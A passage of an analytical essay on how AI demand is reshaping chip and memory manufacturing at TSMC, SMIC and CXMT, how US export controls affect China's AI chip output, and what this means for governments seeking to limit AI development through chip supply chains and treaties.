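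TSMC is raising its capex by about half in 2026, so the higher estimate is no longer far-fetched. But for that estimate to hold, TSMC would have to keep raising its spending at that rate every year.

The table compares Dean's growth rates up to 2027 with two cases in which AI's share stays constant. All three assume that compute per wafer grows by a factor of 1.35 each year.

| | Growth in wafers | Growth in AI's share | Growth in AI compute | Time to grow tenfold |
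|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's forecast to 2027 | 1.15 times | 1.43 times | 2.2 times a year | 2.9 years |
| Constant share, 50% capex growth | 1.27 times | None | 1.7 times a year | 4.3 years |
| Constant share, SEMI's projection | 1.14 times | None | 1.5 times a year | 5.3 years |

Better chips could raise all three growth rates. Patel said Blackwell performed about 20 times as well as Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, when running two large language models at a particular speed, although both generations use versions of N5. Part of the gain came from faster connections between chips, so forecasts based only on calculations per second may understate how much useful work AI companies will get from each wafer.

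AI companies could also add to the supply by going back to N7. TSMC still has a lot of N7 capacity, and Patel thinks companies might use it if compute became valuable enough. But each N7 chip can do less, so a large model has to run on more of them. Data moves far more slowly between chips than within one, so the chips spend more time waiting for it. An N7 wafer would therefore add less compute than you would expect from its transistor count.

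Longer construction times could slow growth in AI compute even if AI companies have the money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that AI developers could once rent the little compute they needed, but further growth requires new data centres and chip factories. AI companies have avoided some of that wait by using wafers that would have gone to phones, since the factories already existed.

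Forecasts for a single AI company also depend on another share that can't keep rising, the company's share of the world's AI compute. Dean expected the leading company's compute to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year through 2027. That is the product of 2.25 for growth in the world's total and 1.5 for growth in the company's share, which he expected to rise from 5–10% in early 2025 to 15–20% by the end of 2027.

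The largest developers can still grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing their compute faster than the world total and forecasts that this will continue in 2026. Within a few years, though, their share may be so large that their growth depends much more on total production. If AI's share of wafers stopped rising at about the same time, the leading company's compute growth would fall from 3.4 times a year to between 1.5 and 1.7 times.

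## Does consumer demand still finance chipmaking in China?

Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV machines or sell freely to foreign AI companies, and they receive state funding, so they depend on phone and PC buyers in different ways from TSMC. China's most advanced foundry gets much of its volume from Huawei's phones. China's largest DRAM maker earned most of its 2025 revenue from memory for phones and similar devices, and the worldwide memory shortage has made it extremely profitable.

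### Huawei's phones and SMIC

Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until US export controls ended the relationship in late 2020. Huawei returned in 2023 with the Mate 60, a phone whose Kirin 9000S processor was made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry. According to *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), SMIC made that chip and the next two Kirins on N+2, a 7nm-class process. The Kirin 9030, in the Mate 80 phones of late 2025, is made on the newer N+3. The research firm TechInsights called N+3 China's most advanced domestic chipmaking to date, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

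Without EUV, SMIC has to expose its finest layers several times with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Its N+3 process packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, an improved version of N7, but the extra steps raise the cost. Huawei's Kirin 9030 also uses a lot of power. Ahmad and Wagner found that its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Oppo and Xiaomi can still have phone chips made at TSMC, but Huawei can't, so SMIC has an anchor customer with no better supplier.

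Phone chips also suit a process with many defects. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Kirin 9020 dies work, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, a wafer would yield:

| Chip | Area of each die | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 1.37 cm² | 70% | about 320 |
| Ascend 950 AI chip (two dies) | about 4 cm² | 35% | about 50 |
| Ascend 910C AI chip (two dies) | about 6.65 cm² | 18% | about 14 |

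This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller in its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that yields on N+3 would be too low for data-centre chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a million Ascend 950s on N+3 in 2026, so poor yields seem to have made the chips expensive without stopping production.

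### How does SMIC divide its wafers?

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ widely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that puts China's total advanced output below 20,000 wafers, presumably also per month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Capacity can exceed output, but with a gap this large, either SMIC's lines are far from full or one of the estimates is wrong.

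In 2025 only a fairly small part of SMIC's capacity went to Ascend chips, because phone chips were better business, according to Patel and colleagues. The yields above allow a rough estimate for 2026:

| Chips made in 2026 | Wafers needed per month |
|---|---|
| 1.07 million Ascend 950s | about 3,500 |
| 430,000 Ascend 910Cs | up to 5,000 |
| 40 million Kirin phone chips | about 10,400 |

The Ascend numbers come from Epoch AI. The phone chip count is hypothetical, based on Epoch AI's statement that Huawei ships tens of millions of phones. The 910Cs would need fewer new wafers if Huawei still had some of the dies it obtained from TSMC through a shell company.

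On these assumptions, Ascend takes 25–45% of Huawei's wafers. Huawei's total of 14,000–19,000 wafers a month fits Nikkei's figure well. If SMIC can make 60,000 wafers a month, Ascend needs only 6–14% of them. The estimate ignores packaging losses and SMIC's other customers. One of these, the AI chip designer Cambricon, was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

When Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone chip and Ascend 910B AI chip needed the same SMIC factory, Huawei gave priority to the AI chip, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. But by late 2025, Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make more Ascend dies than China had HBM for. If so, giving up phone chips would not have produced any more finished HBM-based accelerators.

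Huawei also plans to use its phones to develop LogicFolding, its method of stacking two layers of logic. The method is due in a Kirin phone chip in 2026 and in Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2030, four years later. AI accelerators got TSMC's N5 and N3 about two years after phones. Phone chips are easier to stack because they are smaller and give off much less heat. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of untested two-die stacks will work, compared with 1–2% of stacks made from the largest AI dies.

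Phone sales can't account for all the money behind these processes. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the state-run Global Times (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). That is about a fifteenth of TSMC's revenue, and it includes sales of many chips made on older nodes. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. Huawei also sells network equipment and AI servers, so phone buyers paid for only part of that spending.

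### The shortage makes CXMT rich

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, probably earned at least 60% of its 2025 revenue from consumer devices. LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones, tablets and laptops, provided 66% of revenue, according to the prospectus figures in Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). Another 32% came from DDR, which is used in desktop PCs and servers.

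CXMT lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023 and 7.1 billion in 2024, then earned 1.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of 61.8 billion, according to Yicai's *Chipmaker CXMT Is Cleared for Chinese Mainland's Biggest IPO in Four Years*. It earned 33 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, before HBM had become a significant part of its sales (Tech Buzz China). It expected a profit of 131–132.5 billion yuan, or almost $20 billion, for the first nine months of 2026, according to Li's *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* (2026).

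CXMT's third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, nearly twice its revenue for all of 2025, and its gross margin was 89.5%, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in a year, according to figures the article cites from the research firm Counterpoint, while the whole market grew by 369%, mainly because of higher prices.

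CXMT's quarterly revenue rose by about 102 billion yuan in a year. If it had grown only as fast as the market, its revenue would have risen by roughly 60 billion. The other 40 billion or so came from gaining market share. Higher prices therefore added more to CXMT's revenue than buyers switching from other suppliers did.

YMTC, China's main maker of NAND flash, also had a record year (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year*). Phones and PCs use a lot of NAND, so they probably account for much of YMTC's boom too.

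### Have foreign device makers switched to Chinese memory?

Most of the device makers known to buy from CXMT are Chinese. Caixin Global (2026) lists Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Transsion and Lenovo. Sales outside mainland China and Hong Kong made up only 3% of CXMT's 2025 revenue, though some of its memory reaches foreign consumers in phones and PCs exported by Chinese brands. Apple is rumored to be testing CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China, but testing may not lead to an order.

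Many Chinese phone brands have switched to CXMT's memory. Yicai cites a supply-chain source who estimates that more than 30% of Android phones sold in China, excluding Huawei's, use CXMT's LPDDR, and other sources expect the share to approach 50% soon. TrendForce attributes the change to Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron moving resources to HBM and server memory. CXMT no longer has to offer large discounts, and some of its phone memory costs nearly as much as SK Hynix's.

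Huawei still uses both Chinese and Korean memory. Ahmad and Wagner found Samsung DRAM in the Mate 80 Pro, and a mixture of CXMT and Samsung packages in the Pro Max phones they examined.

Device makers have also invested directly in CXMT. Xiaomi, Transsion and TCL were among the strategic investors in its July 2026 share sale, according to China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026). Alibaba Cloud, which needs memory for data centres, was another.

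CXMT may already depend less on consumers than it did. A source told Yicai that LPDDR makes up more than 40% of CXMT's shipments, and an AI server company in Shenzhen has replaced some of its Micron memory with CXMT's. But even if LPDDR brought in only 40% of third-quarter revenue, that would be about 47 billion yuan, more than CXMT earned from it in all of 2025.

### What did the HBM controls do?

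The US government announced export controls on advanced HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks, worth around $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that month, and that the controls then effectively closed the Chinese market. By then China had bought about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, according to Patel and colleagues.

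The stockpile delayed the effect of the controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's shipments of Ascend chips rose from 507,000 in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025. Many of the chips contained foreign HBM and dies made by TSMC. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, divided by the source of their memory:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Memory similar to phone LPDDR, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
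| Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected Chinese HBM to supply only 250,000–300,000 chips, which is close to Epoch AI's later figure. But they thought LPDDR was unsuitable for the leading language models and didn't expect Huawei to use it in half of its AI chips.

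One version of the Ascend 950 seems to use LPDDR and has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage at which a language model processes a prompt, because prefill needs less bandwidth than writing the answer. CXMT could supply the memory because it was already making LPDDR in volume for phones. Phone buyers therefore directly helped Huawei get round the HBM controls by supporting production of a memory it could use instead.

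CXMT is still struggling to make HBM. It planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's B300, by the end of 2026. Two people told Reuters that only 20–30% of CXMT's chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (Popa, *CXMT to start AI memory production*, 2026). One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that small-scale production has already begun. According to Downing, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

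The shortage is raising prices for Chinese AI companies. Popa reports that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September.

### How many AI chips does China make?

Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Ascends is well above an earlier Huawei plan that people familiar with the matter described to Bloomberg. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* puts that plan at about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all kinds, enough for at most 800,000 two-die chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures that Zhang cites, so it has probably passed the earlier plan. To reach 1.5 million, it would need to make over 900,000 more in the second half.

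IDC's figures imply that companies sold about 2 million data-centre AI chips of all makes in China in the first half. Huawei had 28% of the market and four other Chinese designers together had 19%, so the five sold about 950,000 chips. Nvidia still had 34%. TrendForce forecasts shipments of 5 million high-end AI chips in China in 2026, a figure that probably includes foreign chips.

Counting chips overstates China's output. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips will provide the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's that of 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimate. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

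Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if there were enough HBM to match all of China's advanced logic capacity. At the 18% yield above, making that many chips would take about 58,000 wafers a month, nearly all the capacity they expected SMIC to have. Phone and AI chips would then compete for wafers at SMIC much as they do at TSMC.

### Does AI demand abroad pay for China's way round the controls?

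AI companies elsewhere bought up memory, which raised prices for everyone and pushed Chinese phone brands towards CXMT. CXMT can spend the profit on HBM. The amounts are large compared with what it has raised from investors:

| Source of money for CXMT | Amount |
|---|---|
| Big Fund III, a state chip fund | $2 billion |
| July 2026 share sale, planned size | $4.3 billion |
| Expected profit, January–September 2026 | almost $20 billion |

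But the profit came too late to pay for what CXMT can do now. It stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024, while it was losing money, because it expected tighter US controls. Phone sales did not cover its costs in those years, so outside money, some of it from the state, made up the difference. The state fund's $2 billion was probably worth more to CXMT then than it would be in 2026.

The boom also makes HBM less attractive to produce. HBM will use about 9% of CXMT's wafers in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At third-quarter prices, ordinary DRAM from those wafers would bring in roughly 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) a quarter. CXMT can afford to lose that revenue, but a company interested only in profit would hesitate to switch wafers from a product with a 90% gross margin to HBM, most of which fails. Government pressure or the hope of better yields would have to outweigh the immediate loss.

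Money should matter more for later factories. CXMT's HBM capacity could grow from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. It also expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times over that period. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total computing power at almost 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

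The growing gap in computing power per gigabyte is harder to close with money. Much of it comes from Nvidia's access to denser processes, and ASML can't sell China the EUV machines those processes need at any price. Even SMIC's existing 7nm lines depend on ASML's DUV machines, Patel said in his March interview. He expected that by 2030 China would be able to make its own DUV machines, perhaps 100 a year, and would have working EUV machines but not yet be able to make them in quantity.

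The Council on Foreign Relations also sees export controls as the main reason Huawei is falling behind. The evidence so far supports that view for logic chips, but for memory, equipment and funding both matter. CXMT can't buy some of the newest HBM tools, but Patel and colleagues think older ones would work, more slowly but at little extra cost. Japanese suppliers also still sell CXMT the equipment for making the vertical connections in HBM stacks.

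In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI supposes that China has 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s a year, about 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Building that much memory capacity would be very expensive, and profits from ordinary DRAM could pay for a substantial part of it.

Those profits depend on the shortage. A merchant in Shenzhen told Yicai that CXMT's prices reflect scarce supply more than quality, and might fall if foreign memory makers returned to consumer products. If the shortage lasts as long as IDC expects, CXMT's prices will stay high for well over another year.

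## What does the shift change for governments that want to control AI through chips?

Huawei's shortage of HBM shows that controls on a single component can hold back AI chip production. Some researchers want governments to go further and be able to stop AI development everywhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls this ability an "Off Switch" and argues that governments should build it even if they disagree about whether they will ever need it.

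The standard case for controlling AI through chips comes from Sastry and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that compute is unusually easy to govern. According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence*, governments can detect compute, deny people access to it and measure it, and very few companies produce it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains the first three properties. Training a large model takes buildings and a lot of power, which are hard to hide. Export controls can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. The number of calculations used in training gives a rough measure of how capable a model might be.

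Trained models are much harder to control than chips. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and are easy to copy (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would therefore track chips from the factory onwards. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres because developers may learn to train one model across many small sites.

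AI's growing share of advanced chips has done little to make large data centres harder to find. It matters more for chip factories, because a limit on AI chips would now affect much more of their production, and could affect phones and PCs too.

### Which chokepoints do phones and PCs share?

*Artificial Intelligence* measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four companies scores 2,500. US competition agencies consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

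| Step | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies | Use outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | about 10,000 | 1 | Phone, PC and server chips, and memory |
| CoWoS packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | Little |
| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 | Almost none, but the wafers could make other DRAM |
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 | All advanced chips |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | Most online services |

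The paper has no index for leading-edge logic factories, but it puts 92% of their production in Taiwan. These factories make chips for phones, PCs and AI.

EUV machines are the tightest chokepoint, but limiting them would be a poor choice for a government that wants to spare phone makers. Enverus estimates that AI accounted for only 20–25% of the world's EUV exposures in 2025. If AI's share was 25%, a limit on machines cut total exposures by a fifth, and AI companies outbid everyone else for those that remained, AI chip output would not fall, while other products would lose 27% of their exposures. A limit on leading-edge wafers would have the same problem.

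A limit on CoWoS would do phones little direct harm and would free some N3 wafers, since an AI processor is useless without packaging.

A limit on HBM could even help phone makers. The forecasts by Chiam and colleagues imply that in 2026 AI chips would need about 35 billion gigabits of HBM and consumer devices about 111 billion gigabits of DRAM. HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the wafers used for that HBM could instead make 104–138 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM, roughly as much as all consumer devices need. Cloud companies would buy some of it for their servers, but phone memory would probably still become much cheaper.

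However, the production steps that AI chips don't share with phones are also easier to get around. Huawei is using memory similar to phone LPDDR in half of its 2026 AI chips, and Intel's EMIB-T packaging can replace some CoWoS. By contrast, nobody has a good substitute for EUV machines at the newest nodes. A government that controlled only HBM and CoWoS would have to keep extending its rules as designers changed their chips.

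A government would also have to limit quantities, because a tax on packaging would achieve little. *Artificial Intelligence* notes that an input's price affects the cost of the final product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If packaging made up a hypothetical 5% of an accelerator's cost, doubling its price would add only 5% to that cost. AI companies that are short of chips would readily pay that.

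### Do restrictions cost more now?

In 2019, a ban on AI accelerators would have cost TSMC very little. In the third quarter of 2026, AI chips plausibly brought in $19–22 billion of its $46.7 billion in revenue, so a ban on all new AI chips would cost it 41–47% of that revenue.

Export controls restrict who may buy chips but don't limit how many a foundry may make. While AI companies are queuing for wafers, TSMC can replace a forbidden customer fairly easily, so export controls cost it less than they would if its factories were half-empty. A limit on total AI chip production would cost TSMC much more, because no other group of customers would pay as much for the same wafers.

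AI's growth also creates more opposition to a limit. Barnett lists AI companies' influence and society's dependence on AI among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He thinks governments could reverse the companies' influence but would find the dependence hard to undo. Chipmakers, their shareholders and Taiwan's government now have similar reasons to object to a limit. Phone and PC makers would have reasons to support one, since it could make their memory cheaper.

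### What would happen to the factories in a halt?

The effect on phones would depend on what governments stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. Factories could keep making AI chips, but inspectors would track each one from production to an approved data centre.

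Under the draft treaty, countries that sign can freely trade phone and PC chips, and the machines that make them, with each other. They need approval to sell any advanced chips to countries that don't sign, so people there could find it harder to get new phones, even though phones are not the treaty's target.

The treaty's governing council could also cap AI chip production at a level that allows for replacements and modest growth. Even this cap would cut production sharply. If the world's stock of AI compute grows by 2.25 times a year, as Dean assumed, chips made in the past year make up about 56% of it. If chips last five years, replacing a fifth of the stock each year would take only about 36% of the past year's production.

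Scher and colleagues would consider banning new AI chips if inspectors could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. The factories could still make other chips, but inspectors would have to check that they were not making AI chips.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a moratorium on making cutting-edge chips, which they consider easier to verify. Rival governments could use satellite images and electricity data to confirm that factories had stopped production. These methods work well for a factory that has shut down, but a factory making phone chips would look much the same from outside as one making AI chips. Governments that wanted to let phone chip production continue would have to send inspectors inside, which would remove much of the plan's advantage.

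If governments banned only AI chips, the lines could return to consumer products to very different degrees:

| Line | Likely use after a ban on AI chips |
|---|---|
| N5 and N3 | Phone, PC and server processors, with a lot of capacity left over |
| N2 | Phone processors, already a large part of demand |
| A16 | N2 chips on the steps the two processes share, with little use for the new power wiring |
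| HBM | Ordinary DRAM from the same wafers, with the stacking machines idle |
| CoWoS | Few consumer products |

Without AI orders, N3 would have far more capacity than phones could use. Epoch AI estimates N3 output in late 2025 at about 445,000 wafers a quarter. At that rate, AI's share of just under 60% in 2026 amounts to about a million wafers a year, while Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers to use 437,000. Phone makers would have to more than triple their N3 orders to replace AI orders, at a time when phone sales are falling.

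Consumers could probably still pay for another node. Without AI, TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $25–28 billion, or $99–111 billion annualized. That is more than its revenue of about $90 billion in 2024, when it was preparing N2 for production. If TSMC kept capex at a third of revenue, as in 2025, it would spend $33–37 billion a year, compared with about $30 billion in 2024. It would build fewer factories for the next node and might take longer to finish it. The revenue estimate is somewhat optimistic, because TSMC could not charge as much for wafers without AI companies competing for them.

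A later halt would hurt TSMC more. At its third-quarter costs, TSMC would still make an operating profit of about $5–8 billion a quarter without AI. Two more years of construction could add almost $7 billion a quarter in depreciation, which would leave it close to breaking even. Governments that might want a halt in 2028 have reason to slow construction now or plan for subsidies.

A halt that spared phone chips would also leave governments with a long-term risk. Under the MIRI draft treaty, monitoring of a factory ends once its owner has converted it to other products under supervision. But foundries can convert logic lines back, so a country that left the treaty could start making AI processors on its phone-chip lines within months.

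Dismantling the HBM stacking and CoWoS lines would make that harder, with almost no effect on phone buyers. The delay might be short, though. TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2025, so a country with the right suppliers could perhaps rebuild a useful amount in a year or two.

### Can inspectors count AI chips more easily?

A factory that makes mostly AI chips is easier to audit. Suppose inspectors know how many wafers it makes but not which chips are on them. If the owner says 10% of the wafers are for AI, the true number could be up to ten times as high. If the owner says 86%, which is the forecast for N3 as a whole in 2027, the true number could be at most 16% higher.

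But even a small percentage of the industry's output is a lot of chips. At the late-2025 rate, one per cent of a year's N3 wafers is about 18,000. With 38 usable large dies per wafer, the earlier estimate for a process with many defects, those wafers would yield about 340,000 two-die accelerators. Scher and colleagues want to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Inspectors could never count wafers precisely enough to detect the diversion of so few chips, so they would also have to follow the dies through packaging and count the HBM stacks.

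Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily tell AI chips from phone chips by looking for a large amount of HBM and for specialised circuits that multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI models. But the HBM test would miss the Huawei AI chips that use other memory. It also works only after packaging, because a bare processor die has no HBM attached. Inspectors at the wafer factory would need to see the chip's design.

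The number of factories making AI chips is growing too. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most AI chips were made on versions of TSMC's N5 process, and that probably only two or three factories could make them. AI companies now also use N3 and N2, and TSMC is building more factories. Inspectors will therefore have to visit more factories, though each may be easier to audit.

TSMC's new factories also offer governments an opportunity, because planning for cameras and counting points now would cost less than adding them later. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidelines for designing plants that inspectors can check cheaply.

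### Will scarcity weaken the chokepoints?

High prices attract new suppliers. If enough of them succeed, from Samsung and Intel to CXMT, governments will have more companies to control.

A few new suppliers would not change measured concentration much. If TSMC's share of advanced packaging fell to 70% and Intel took 20%, the index would fall from 8,100 to about 5,300. If a newcomer took 10% of the HBM market and the three existing suppliers lost share proportionally, the HBM index would fall from 4,174 to about 3,480. Both figures would still be far above the 1,800 threshold. Foundries outside China would still buy their EUV machines from ASML, so that chokepoint would remain.

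A new supplier's location matters more than its effect on the index. US rules can apply to an American or Korean manufacturer. A Chinese HBM manufacturer would weaken American control much more, though it would not necessarily weaken a treaty that China had signed.

Barnett wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated, which he thinks is considerably easier than finding chips already sold. He expects that if manufacturing spread to more companies and places, new chips would be much harder to track and governments would struggle to reverse the change.

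Governments may not have long to act. Many proposals depend on meters built into AI chips to count the chips' calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari wrote, they would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and 2034. If C.C. Wei is right that a designer needs about five years to change foundries, Samsung and Intel could be making large numbers of AI chips before then.

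Ben Thompson of Stratechery instead wants more foundries to compete with TSMC. He worries about the shortage of chips and about dependence on Taiwan. China could destroy TSMC's factories with missiles, and would have a strong reason to do so if the United States alone had AI that gave it a decisive military advantage.

Thompson would therefore let Chinese companies buy chips from both Nvidia and TSMC, which would give China a stake in keeping TSMC's factories intact. He would still ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called selling advanced AI chips to China "a big mistake" because of the risk to national security.

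Governments could still monitor chip production if there were more foundries, because Samsung and Intel are large, well-known companies and a treaty could cover their factories as well as TSMC's. The deeper disagreement is about how many AI chips the world should have. Thompson wants more competition among foundries because it would increase the supply, but that gives anyone who wants to slow AI development a good reason to oppose it. A government that worries more about losing TSMC in a war than about the pace of AI could reasonably support it.

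### When is a gaming card an AI chip?

Gaming cards do the same kind of calculations as AI accelerators, so any limit has to separate the two. Scher and colleagues set the limit at clusters with the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 calculations, the point at which the treaty requires approval for a training run. They take two years to reach the banned level of 10^24.

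This limit would affect very few people at home. If a gaming card had a quarter of an H100's speed, someone would need more than 64 of them to exceed the limit. But an internet café with 100 fast gaming PCs on one network might exceed it, so officials would have to decide what counts as a cluster.

The limit would also have to fall as developers found better algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the calculations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, one of those hypothetical gaming cards could do a task that now needs 16 H100s in just under four years from now. Barnett cites estimates as high as a sixtyfold improvement a year, which would shorten the wait to about one year. Compute limits would then stop working, so the MIRI researchers also want to restrict research on algorithms.

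Running a trained model takes much less hardware than training it, so if someone released a dangerous model, even a few gaming cards might matter. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers, but their options include limiting sales of PCs and gaming cards, which they consider one of the least developed. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

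For now, limited memory is one reason governments can leave consumer devices out of AI controls. A model with a terabyte of weights needs as much memory as 83 phones with 12 gigabytes each. Phones and ordinary PCs can run only much smaller models, or heavily compressed ones. AI companies are driving up the price of memory, which makes consumer devices that could run the largest models more expensive to build.

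Limiting the connections between chips could also help. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within a group of chips but only slow ones to the outside. Companies could still use the chips to answer users' questions, which requires moving little data in or out of the group, but could not easily link several groups to train a large model. The limit would not affect gamers who use a single card.

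### What do US export rules do about consumer chips?

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already separates AI chips from consumer chips. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* rewrote the definition of controlled AI chips. The rule also added an exemption for consumer chips and required exporters to notify BIS about some chips just below the performance limit, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

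BIS added a note to the definition in a rule published in the Federal Register (2025). Foundries must now presume that certain advanced logic chips are AI chips for data centres unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). In November 2026, BIS gave designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Phone processors use the same nodes, so a Chinese phone company may find it harder to show a foundry that its processor isn't an AI chip.

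The November change is part of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November and is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they can't buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know AI chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) had already explained in May that licence requirements cover Chinese companies' operations abroad.

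Morrison Foerster puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, or 47 times the limit in the MIRI treaty. Ordinary owners of gaming cards would fall far below it. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

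BIS now also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks buyers there might pass them on. Sales to American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them.

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which they had normally refused. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its shipments to American users. The exporter also has to certify that the sale won't delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from chips made for American users on similar or newer nodes.

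The wording about foundry capacity covers integrated circuits in general, so it protects American phone buyers as well as AI companies. The condition is also very hard to meet while factories are full. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 on a version of N5 and can use N5 machines for many other chips, so almost any wafer used for an H200 could have been used for another chip for an American customer. If BIS applied the condition strictly, it would have to refuse nearly every sale until the shortage ended.
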